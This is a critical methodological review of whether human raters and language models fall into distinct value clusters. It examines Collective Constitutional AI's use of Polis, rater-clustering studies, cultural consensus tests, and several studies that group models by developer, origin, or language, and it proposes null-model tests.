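*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in 2023 to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. These add up to 1,094, more than the stated number of participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

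The groups influenced which principles entered the constitution. The researchers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus,

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with the statement. They took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. The aim was to stop a majority from outvoting a group that strongly objected.

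This measure can be useful even if the groups are two parts of a continuum, because a statement needs support in both parts to score well. But it protects only minorities that the algorithm has put in their own group. Suppose one group contains 65% of participants, including a minority (10% of all participants) who reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Agreement is 85% in that group and 100% in the other, so the statement scores 0.85 and passes. If the minority had its own group, the score would be close to zero.

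Most statements were not very divisive. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index that is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agree and disagree votes are equal. The median was 0.25, which equals an 88–12 split if nobody passes. They concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. Two distinct clusters could still exist if they differed sharply on a few statements, but the paper doesn't compare the two groups with data that have no clusters.

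The model trained on the public constitution was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. These results concern the chosen principles and don't depend on whether the opinion groups were distinct.

### What missing votes do to the groups

The paper gives an average of 34 votes per participant, although its totals imply 38. Either way, at least 86% of the cells in the matrix were empty. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff classifies as open-ended, the median participant voted on 15% of the available statements.

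Replacing missing votes with averages pulls everyone toward the center. If people vote on a random fraction f of the statements, the distance between the averages of two opinion groups shrinks to f times its full size, while the random scatter of individuals shrinks only to √f times its full size. The correction in step 4 divides both by √f, which restores the scatter to its original size but leaves the distance between the groups at √f times what it would be with complete votes.

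With the voting rates in the constitution exercise, √f is a little over a third. Two equal groups five standard deviations apart would then appear less than two standard deviations apart, too close for the distribution to dip between them. Missing votes can therefore hide distinct clusters, but the software would still report groups because it always reports at least two. The actual loss of separation may be smaller, because Polis tends to show people the statements that best separate participants.

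Small and colleagues describe their treatment of missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc" and expect to replace it with a better method. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects on democratic grounds that filling in a missing vote attributes to a participant an attitude they never expressed.

### How researchers choose the number of rater groups

Studies that cluster paid raters often choose the number of groups for reasons unrelated to whether the data separate into groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any item received, so if the item with the fewest labels has three, there are three clusters. Under this data-processing choice, collecting more labels per item would increase the number of "perspectives".

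*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) uses k-means to cluster people who labeled texts as sexist or not. For English, three clusters gave the highest silhouette score, 0.43. Their members labeled texts sexist 22%, 44% and 64% of the time, and the middle cluster held 224 of the 348 annotators. This pattern could easily arise if annotators varied along a single scale of willingness to call a text sexist.

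For Spanish, the silhouette score was higher for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.355). The study still used three, partly because this reduced the average difference between an annotator's yes rate and the cluster's from 0.099 to 0.059. But even if yes rates were evenly spread, dividing them into three equal intervals instead of two would reduce that difference by a third. Three clusters may work better for the study's purpose of building AI agents that imitate different annotators, but they aren't evidence of three kinds of annotator.

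### Testing rater groups by prediction

A more demanding test is whether groups predict judgments that the analyst didn't use to form them. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A language model reads some of a rater's judgments and writes a "value profile", a short description of the values behind them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model then predicts the rater's other judgments from this profile. The researchers used half the raters for training and the other half for testing.

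The researchers compared how much different kinds of information about a rater improved the predictions. On the four largest datasets, a selection of the rater's past judgments helped most. The written profiles retained more than 70% of that benefit. Demographics helped little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly informative.

To form clusters, the team chose from 100 written profiles the two, four or eight that together predicted best when each rater was assigned to the most suitable one. They then assigned new raters to clusters using some of their judgments and tested the predictions on the rest. In all three large datasets with demographic data, the clusters predicted better than the best single demographic grouping. Grouping raters into two clusters worked better than grouping them by country on DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings.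 Four clusters worked better than religiosity on a hate speech dataset and ideology on the opinion survey.

This is good evidence that the clusters capture something stable about raters. But the comparison with demographic groupings favors the clusters, because only the clusters are based on raters' earlier judgments.

Clusters did not outperform detailed profiles of each individual. Eight clusters roughly matched the individual profiles on DICES and the opinion survey, but lost much more information on the hate speech data and a dataset of moral judgments. Predictions kept improving as the number of clusters rose from two to eight, with no sign of a natural number of groups.

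Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and the opinion survey may fall into a few "modes", because two clusters retained 60% and 51% of the information in raters' own judgments. Raters spread along a continuum could give similar figures. Splitting a normally distributed scale in half retains 64% of its variance, and splitting it into eight parts retains about 97%. This comparison is rough because the study measures prediction loss, not variance. But the two DICES clusters differ mainly in overall sensitivity to toxicity, which seems like a continuum.

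Researchers could use prediction to help distinguish clusters from a continuum by adding a model that gives each rater a position on a few continuous scales. If raters form distinct clusters, cluster membership should predict about as well as exact position. If position predicts clearly better, the clusters leave out real differences between their members.

### One reward model or several

Several reward models can match the split in people's preferences better than one, even without any clusters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines simple reward models, each of which always picks one of two replies, and tests whether their combined vote matches the split among people. On new prompts, two to four models often matched that split better than any single model of that type could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

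Two models can predict raters' choices better than one partly because of arithmetic. If 70% of people prefer reply A, a single model that always picks A predicts 100%, a squared error of 0.09. Adding a second model that always picks B, and weighting the two at 70% and 30%, predicts the split exactly, even if every rater has the same preferences and chooses A with a probability of 70%. The improvement shows that one fixed choice represents disagreement badly, but not that the disagreement comes from separate groups.

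Other methods do without groups. A common one gives every rater i a single number β_i for how closely that person's choices follow a shared reward r:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)=\sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(y_1)-r(y_0)]\big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. Raters with a low β choose more randomly, so a clustering algorithm could separate careful raters from careless ones even though all of them have the same values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this model reduces all differences between raters to one number, and discusses richer personalized models.

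*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model to infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. Someone whose preferences fall between two typical profiles can get an intermediate reward function.

### Cultural consensus theory and its eigenvalue test

Anthropologists use a different method, cultural consensus theory, to test whether a population contains one group or several. Introduced in 1986, it treats a questionnaire as a test with an unknown answer key. If people share one culture, those who know it well should agree with one another. The analyst builds a matrix of agreement between every pair of respondents and computes its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern explains. By convention, analysts conclude that the respondents share one answer key if the largest eigenvalue is at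 least three times the second largest.

The threshold of 3 is only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios for eight datasets, and four were below 3. The consensus model still worked well on those four. Two of them contained questions about state capitals, which have one correct answer key.

The test can also miss real groups. Suppose there are two equally large groups, with agreement a within each and b between them, both corrected for chance. With many respondents, the ratio is approximately

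$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}=\frac{a+b}{a-b}$$

The ratio exceeds 3 whenever b is more than half of a, so two groups with clearly different answers can be mistaken for one culture. Small minorities are even easier to miss. If 10% of respondents have an answer key unrelated to everyone else's and a is the same in both groups, the ratio is 9.

A low ratio doesn't establish distinct groups either, because the second eigenvalue is also large when people vary smoothly between two answer keys. The test measures the number of dimensions of agreement but can't show whether people fall into separate groups along them.

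Respondents can pass the test easily when they are not independent. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies it to a panel for each of 20 countries, made up of four personas played by the same language model. With one model, all 20 panels passed, with a median ratio of 23.3. But pairs of personas gave the same answer about 95% of the time, so the high ratio is unsurprising.

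*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compares consensus among WVS respondents with consensus among ten language models, measuring consensus by the first eigenvalue's share of the total. On corruption, the models' share was higher by 0.12 in five countries with little ethnic diversity and by 0.23 in five more diverse ones. On happiness, it was lower by 0.31 in the less diverse countries and by 0.03 in the more diverse ones. Each model answered under six prompts, and this repetition may have raised the models' apparent consensus. The study's score for how well someone knows the culture also ignores whether that person's link to the consensus is positive or negative, so a person who consistently gave the opposite answers could score highly.

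Gürkan and Suchow (2024, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*) replaced the eigenvalue test with a mixture model that estimates the number of answer keys. They applied it to 2,105 US adults' answers to 62 questions about AI, collected in September 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They found four "cultures", with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. One was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative.

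The result is fair evidence against a single shared view, but weaker evidence for four distinct ones. The groups are ordered from negative to positive, and a mixture model could produce such groups from attitudes that vary along one skewed scale. The model does allow for individual response habits, so the groups are less likely to merely reflect how people use the answer scale.

### A null model for raters

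No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested rater clusters derived from the data against artificial raters without clusters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* uses random divisions and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* uses shuffled names, but both do so to test other claims.

A suitable null model would give each artificial rater a position on a few continuous scales, a personal threshold for answers such as "unsafe" and a personal level of randomness. The artificial raters would judge the same items as the real ones, with the same judgments missing. For Polis, the test would process the artificial votes in the same way as the real ones, by filling empty cells, reducing the data to two components and trying each number of groups from two to five. The votes from the constitution exercise are public, so anyone could run this test on them.

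## Groupings of language models by their values

Clustering language models by their values raises two difficulties. First, a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, the order of the options or random sampling, so researchers have to show that value profiles are reliable before comparing them. Second, many models share training data or a base model (the model from which a developer trains finished versions), and some learn from the outputs of the same teacher model. A cluster of models with similar values may therefore reflect only their shared origins.

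### How much a model's answers depend on the prompt

Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that details that shouldn't matter can change a large share of a model's moral judgments. They gave each model text versions of dilemmas from the Moral Machine and asked it to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". They then altered the prompt but not the dilemma. The table shows how many answers changed. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

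| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labeled (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Order of the two scenarios swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Different separator between sections | 22% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

A model choosing at random between two answers would change its answer half the time. Some of the changes may be random, because the models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in their answers. The models are also old, and the largest was the most consistent in most of the tests. But even that model changed a fifth of its judgments when the only change was to replace the labels with letters.

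A habit of always giving the same answer can create clusters that don't reflect values. Oh and Demberg noticed that an earlier study had not balanced its dilemmas, so choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 75% of the time and spared pets rather than humans about as often. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor larger groups and to prefer pets to humans. Two such models would have identical profiles and form a perfect cluster, even though neither had weighed the options. On a balanced set of dilemmas, one version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 99% of the time.

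Averaging over many prompts helps, but only with the features that vary between them. Let V be the variance between models in their true scores on some value. Let N be the variance from models' individual reactions to the prompt's background, and O the variance from their reactions to a format that all the prompts share, such as the order of the options. With k backgrounds, the reliability of the average is

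$$R=\frac{V}{V+O+N/k}$$

If V and O are both 1 and N is 4, reliability is 0.17 with one background and 0.50 with 625. More backgrounds would never raise it above 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues used 625 backgrounds that combine four kinds of pressure (economic hardship, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy) at five levels each, a serious attempt to average out the effects of context. But they don't report varying the order of the answers, so a model's preference for the first or last option could still affect its profile. They also found that one prompt written to shift a model's values raised the power score of Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

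Even a reliable profile may describe little beyond answers to questionnaires or test prompts. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* tests this with 43,960 chat questions that each let a model express either of two values. It reports that a model's ranking of values sometimes predicted its behavior in other situations, but not consistently.

### Groups that restate a family tree

The data in Zhang and colleagues' article allow a rough test of how much a model's ancestry matters. Their main table gives each model's distance from the average WVS respondent. Five families have more than one model in the table, for a total of 17 models. Family accounts for 89% of the variance in distance among these 17, while random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. For example, OpenAI's six GPT models are all between 0.95 and 1.14 from the average respondent, and Anthropic's two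 Claude models are at 0.61 and 0.64.

Part of this could be due to size rather than ancestry, because models in the same family often have similar sizes. The two Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, are both small and unusually close to the average person. Two models can also be equally far from the average person but in different directions. But a clustering algorithm could clearly rediscover some of these families without any information about the models' developers.

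The full set of 106 models makes this more likely. The article's appendix lists 36 versions of Qwen and 14 of Meta's Llama. If all of them are among the 106, two families make up nearly half the set. Zhang and colleagues include family in a regression, along with model size and whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. However, the article doesn't report the coefficients, and the comparison with human archetypes doesn't adjust for family.

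Related models also talk about morality in similar ways. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral vocabulary of models from several developers. Small models trained on human feedback shared a recognizable vocabulary with much larger models from the same family, while a version of Qwen trained for programming used a noticeably sparser one. Later training can therefore make related models differ, and a family tree based only on base models would miss some important relationships.

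### How Zhang and colleagues formed the five archetypes

Zhang and colleagues found their archetypes by applying hierarchical clustering to a stratified random sample of 20,000 WVS respondents. They then assigned each of the remaining 75,000 or so respondents the archetype of the most similar person in the sample.

Neither the article nor its appendices report the linkage rule, the silhouette value used to choose five groups, any stability test or any comparison with data that have no clusters. Both refer readers to a supplement and released code for the settings. The missing linkage rule matters because the archetypes each contain between 10.5% and 37.1% of respondents, and one would expect Ward's rule to produce this kind of division whether or not there are gaps between the groups.

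The UMAP plot of the respondents gives some evidence against gaps between groups. It shows a connected mass, as Zhang and colleagues describe, even though UMAP tends to create islands. If the ten value scores contained five distinct clusters, UMAP would probably have separated them.

The scores are also open to doubt. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each WVS question measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, seems the more obvious choice. Some of the five belong to the same families as the models under study.

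Some values may also be measured with very few questions. In later tests on two models, every reported change in stimulation is a multiple of 0.125, and every change in power is close to a multiple of one-sixth. Averages of two questions would change in steps of these sizes. If people's scores for these values also average only two questions, they will vary more than scores that average many, and have more effect on the distance between people. If answers to questions about the same value correlate at 0.2, for example, an average of two questions has 2.5 times the variance of an average of twenty.

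Power and stimulation distinguish some archetypes more than other values do. Dynamic Challengers score 0.85 on stimulation and 0.69 on power, while the Conventional Authority archetype scores high on power and near zero on stimulation. Answers to a few questions could therefore account for much of the division.

The Quiet Conformist, low on all ten values, is the archetype most likely to reflect response style. The published scoring formula doesn't center people's ratings, so a habit of avoiding high answers could produce this profile. The archetype's average profile is 0.499 from the global mean, about as far as someone who scored just 0.16 below average on every value. The archetype is most common in South Asia, Southeast Asia and parts of the Middle East, which could reflect regional differences in answering habits or in values. Centering each person's scores and clustering again would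 show whether the group still appears.

The archetypes' names are also unreliable. The text describes the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the main table lists power, universalism and conformity as that archetype's three highest values. The text describes the Driven Achiever as combining power with self-direction, but the table lists universalism, tradition and conformity.

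### Whether models form a tight core outside the human range

Zhang and colleagues call their central finding "value crystallization". They argue that training concentrates models' values in a small region unlike that of any human group. To measure this, they treat each model and each nation as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and compute the 2-Wasserstein distance between model m and human group h:

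$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_m-\mu_h\rVert^2+D(\Sigma_m,\Sigma_h)$$

The squared difference between the means measures how far apart the two distributions are. The term D measures how much they differ in spread and shape, and is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal. The largest distance between two nations is 0.484, and most models are farther than that from their nearest nation. About 91.9% of the squared gap comes from the difference in means.

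Nations are an easy benchmark to exceed because each national mean averages over a thousand or more people, so nations lie much closer together than individuals do. The Dynamic Challenger archetype, which includes about one respondent in ten, has its center 0.691 from the average person. Six of the 22 models in the main table are closer to the average person than that, so their distance alone doesn't put them outside the human range. According to the table's caption, the archetype itself "lies outside the natural range of human values space", but this cannot be true of a group of about 10,000 survey respondents.

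A more serious problem is that the article scores people and models with different formulas. A person's score on a value is the average of answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's score is a signed sum, in which answers to some questions count negatively. If a question counts against tradition, for example, the person's formula could score the answer s as 1 − s, while the model's formula would score it as −s. Suppose a quarter of a value's questions were of this kind, and the analyst divided the model's sum by the number of questions. A model that answered exactly like a person would then score 0.25 lower on that value. If this happened on all ten values, it would be enough to place the model 0.79 away from the person.

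Such an error would shift the mean and leave the spread unchanged, so a large contribution from the means does not rule it out. The claim depends on scoring people and models the same way, which the released code may well do. The question matters because some of the distances are large. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, is 1.505 from the average person, equivalent to a difference of about 0.48 on every value.

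Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of 21 representative models (their table lists 22) vary less than any nation does. This does not by itself show that models are unusually uniform, because a nation's variance measures differences between people, whereas a model's variance measures differences between its own answers across 625 backgrounds. A single person who answered the survey in 625 imagined situations would probably vary less than a whole nation too. It is more surprising that the other ten models vary at least as much as the most uniform nation, which could mean that they are very sensitive to the prompt.

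The scoring also removes some of a model's variation. For each background, it uses the average answer implied by the model's probabilities, whereas a survey respondent gives one answer. A model with a 50% probability of answering yes scores 0.5 every time, while an evenly split group of people produces a mix of zeros and ones. Sampling one answer per question from the model would make the comparison fairer, but the variation across the 625 backgrounds would still be closer to one person's than to a nation's.

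The article also reports a "dispersion" for each model, but computes it on the two-dimensional UMAP map, where sizes have no fixed meaning. The closed models average 0.159 and the open ones 0.110, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the closed models have more fully crystallized values.

A better test of whether models lie outside the human range would use the original ten dimensions. An analyst could measure the distance from each model to the most similar of the 95,000 respondents, and from each respondent to the most similar other respondent. If models and people were scored identically and the distances for models were still much larger than is typical for people, models would occupy a region with few or no people.

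### Resemblance among models and clusters of models

Language models can resemble one another by human standards whether or not they form clusters. Suppose people's scores on some value range from 0 to 1. Four models that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 resemble one another closely and form no clusters. Four models that score 0.50, 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59 are also close together compared with people, but they form two pairs with a gap between them. Evidence that models differ little compared with people is therefore not evidence that sparse regions separate groups of them, or vice versa.

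Standardizing scores can hide how much models differ. If an analyst rescales the scores on each question to have the same variance across models, four nearly identical models look as spread out on a plot as four very different ones. Scaling the axes of a principal component plot to fit the data has the same effect.

The claim that today's models share a narrow set of values implies that they resemble one another, and the published distances don't support that well. Doubao 1.5, a ByteDance model, lies 0.536 from the average person and Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 away, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart, twice the largest distance between nations. Without Gemini, the closed model farthest from the average person is GPT-4o mini, at 1.138, which is still at least 0.602 from Doubao. All three are closed models, which supposedly form the most tightly packed group.

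The six GPT models, DeepSeek's chat model, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and GLM-4 9B from Zhipu AI may form a smaller core. All nine are at a distance of 0.92 to 1.15 from the average person, and all have stimulation as their highest value. They come from four developers, so a single model family doesn't explain the pattern. But if stimulation is measured by two questions, their agreement on it may only mean that they answer those two questions similarly.

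Zhang and colleagues also match each model to its nearest human archetype. Of the 12 closed models, nine are nearest to the Dynamic Challenger, but six of those nine are GPT models. Of all 22 models, ten are nearest to this archetype, so fewer than half match the one that the article calls dominant. Closely related models can also get different labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a Dynamic Challenger and Claude Opus 4.6 is a Conventional Authority, although the two are almost equally far from the average person.

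A model can be far from its nearest archetype. Gemini 2.5 Pro is labeled Conventional Authority but is at least 1.189 from that archetype's center, which is only 0.316 from the average person. Gemini's three highest values are universalism, hedonism and benevolence, while the archetype's highest is power, so the label gives almost no information about Gemini's profile.

### Dendrograms of models by moral judgments

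Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, built dendrograms of about 20 models. They completed sentences such as "In {country}, {topic} is {judgment}" with opposite judgments, for example "right" and "wrong". For most models, the score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two versions:

$$\Delta=\log p(M_{\text{moral}})-\log p(M_{\text{nonmoral}})$$

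They averaged this difference over five pairs of judgments. Each model's profile consists of its scores for every combination of country and topic. One tree uses 55 countries and 19 topics from the WVS, and the other uses 39 countries and eight topics from a Pew Research Center survey. The distance between two models is 1 minus the correlation of their profiles. The article doesn't name the linkage rule, and it reports neither a stability test nor a comparison with data that have no clusters.

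These profiles describe what models associate with different countries, not the models' own values. A model can predict that people in one country accept divorce and people in another reject it without favoring either view. The trees may therefore partly group models by how accurately they reproduce the surveys.

If two models correlate with the World Values Survey (WVS) at r₁ and r₂, and their errors are unrelated, they should correlate with each other at about r₁r₂. Google's Gemma 9B correlates with the WVS at 0.44 and the smallest Qwen model at −0.41, so their expected correlation is −0.18. This is consistent with the weak or negative correlations that Mohammadi and colleagues find between Qwen models and models such as Gemma. Differences in accuracy alone could produce that separation, without any distinct moral outlooks.

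Accuracy can't explain every branch. The smallest GPT-2 model correlates with the WVS at 0.21 and the large one at 0.01, so their expected correlation with each other is almost zero. But they are one of the closest pairs in the WVS tree, and the medium-sized GPT-2 joins them soon after. They seem to share errors, as one would expect of models from the same family. The three larger Llama models, however, have quite different correlations with the survey (0.16, 0.04 and −0.33), so models from the same family don't necessarily make similar judgments.

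OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models, so Mohammadi and colleagues asked these models for a rating between −1 and 1 instead. They acknowledge that the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, but their trees include both. The GPT models join the others only near the top of the WVS tree, which could reflect their judgments or the change of method.

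The two trees use different surveys, so they offer a partial replication. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the trees as similar, with some clusters differing, but don't measure how closely they match. One striking difference is that GPT-2 is close to Gemma 9B, a much newer model from another developer, in the Pew tree. Cutting both trees into the same number of groups and computing the adjusted Rand index between them would show how much of the grouping depends on the questions.

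*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a dendrogram more cautiously. It clusters six moral concepts, such as care and loyalty, inside one small model and tests whether they split into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. It includes a bootstrap check and counts the possible splits. There are only ten, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.10. The predicted split never ranked above fourth. A tree of 20 models allows far more divisions, but the number of independent model families in it can be almost as small as six.

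### Divisions by developer, country of origin and language

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) claims that models group by developer. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenarios, each about a violation of a principle such as fairness, loyalty or authority. Kirgis then plotted the ratings on two principal components and saw "significant clustering" by developer. All the OpenAI models except GPT-3.5 Turbo lay to the left of every other model.

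The word "significant" doesn't refer to a statistical test, and Kirgis reports no clustering algorithm. The effect of developer is also hard to separate from that of model family, because nearly all of each developer's models in this study are related. The plot is also consistent with a gradient, since newer and more capable models generally lie farther from the average American's answers. The separation of OpenAI's newer models could be part of that trend.

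The study also scored models in two different ways. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis calculated a score from the probabilities of the three most likely ratings. For the other models, he averaged ten answers. This difference alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's models group together, since xAI's models lie elsewhere on the plot. But the study used only one wording of the rating instructions, so models from the same developer could also group together because they react similarly to that wording.

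Models that one company trains from another company's base model could help separate the possible causes of these groupings. If they group with other models from the company that did the later training, developers' choices probably matter. If they group with the original base model, shared ancestry is the better explanation.

A model's country of origin has much less effect on its values than one might expect. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. They gave each model a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable, repeating both 20 times in each condition. They also centered and rescaled every profile.

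All the models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the WVS questions, their similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference to how much more it resembled Americans.

Part of the models' lean toward Americans may come from the measure. Haslett and colleagues found that, on the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The lean was substantially greater for each of the 20 models, so the measure doesn't explain all of it.

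The prompt affected similarity more than the model's country of origin did. On the WVS questions, similarity rose by 0.042 when the language of the prompt matched the participant's nationality, by 0.038 when the model played a citizen of the participant's country, and by only 0.008 when the model came from that country. Anyone who tested Chinese models only in Chinese and American models only in English could easily mistake an effect of language for an effect of origin.

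The regressions that Haslett and colleagues describe have no term for developer or model family. Each pairing of a person and a model counts as one observation, so the tens of thousands of observations involve only 20 models from ten companies. This makes small effects look more certain than they are. A suitable test would randomly reassign the country labels among the companies. With four American and six Chinese companies, there are only 210 ways to assign the labels.

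A smaller comparison, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), reaches a different conclusion. It reports that two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, together closely reflect Chinese values, even though DeepSeek on its own departs from them. Because the two models disagree, they are poor evidence of a Chinese cluster. One of the study's comparisons also prompts each model in its "native" language, so it can't separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the prompt language.

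The same model can make different judgments in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Every model answered in all six languages, so model family cannot explain the differences between languages. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had also judged, the models' agreement with those speakers ranged from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, on a scale from 0 to 1.

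Low agreement in Hindi could simply reflect weaker command of Hindi, so these figures don't show that models adopt a different morality in each language. The reasons one model gave were more alike across languages than the judgments were. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs the consequences of an action, was the most common in every language but Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. Farid and colleagues found that similarity between languages didn't vary systematically with the origin of the dilemmas. Six languages are also too few to establish clusters.

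| Proposed grouping | Basis | Model family | Prompt noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core of models outside the human range | Distances from people and a UMAP map | In a separate regression, but not in the grouping | 625 backgrounds; no variation in answer order reported |
| Branches by moral judgments | Dendrogram using 1 − r | No adjustment reported | Average over five word pairs |
| Developer | Plot of two principal components | Almost inseparable from developer | One wording; ten answers or token probabilities |
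| Country of origin | Regression on similarity to people | No term in the regressions described | 20 runs, two languages, three personas |
| Language | The same models in six languages | Held constant | Check that translations kept their meaning |

Of these divisions, only language is compared with model family held constant, and that comparison concerns differences within models. For groups of separate models, the best-supported finding is that models from the same family often resemble one another. To show more than that, a researcher could keep one model from each family, test it with several wordings and answer orders, and see whether any groups remain. But this would leave a very small sample. The 21 models in the study of developers would shrink to six, too few to find clusters reliably with any of the tests in this report.
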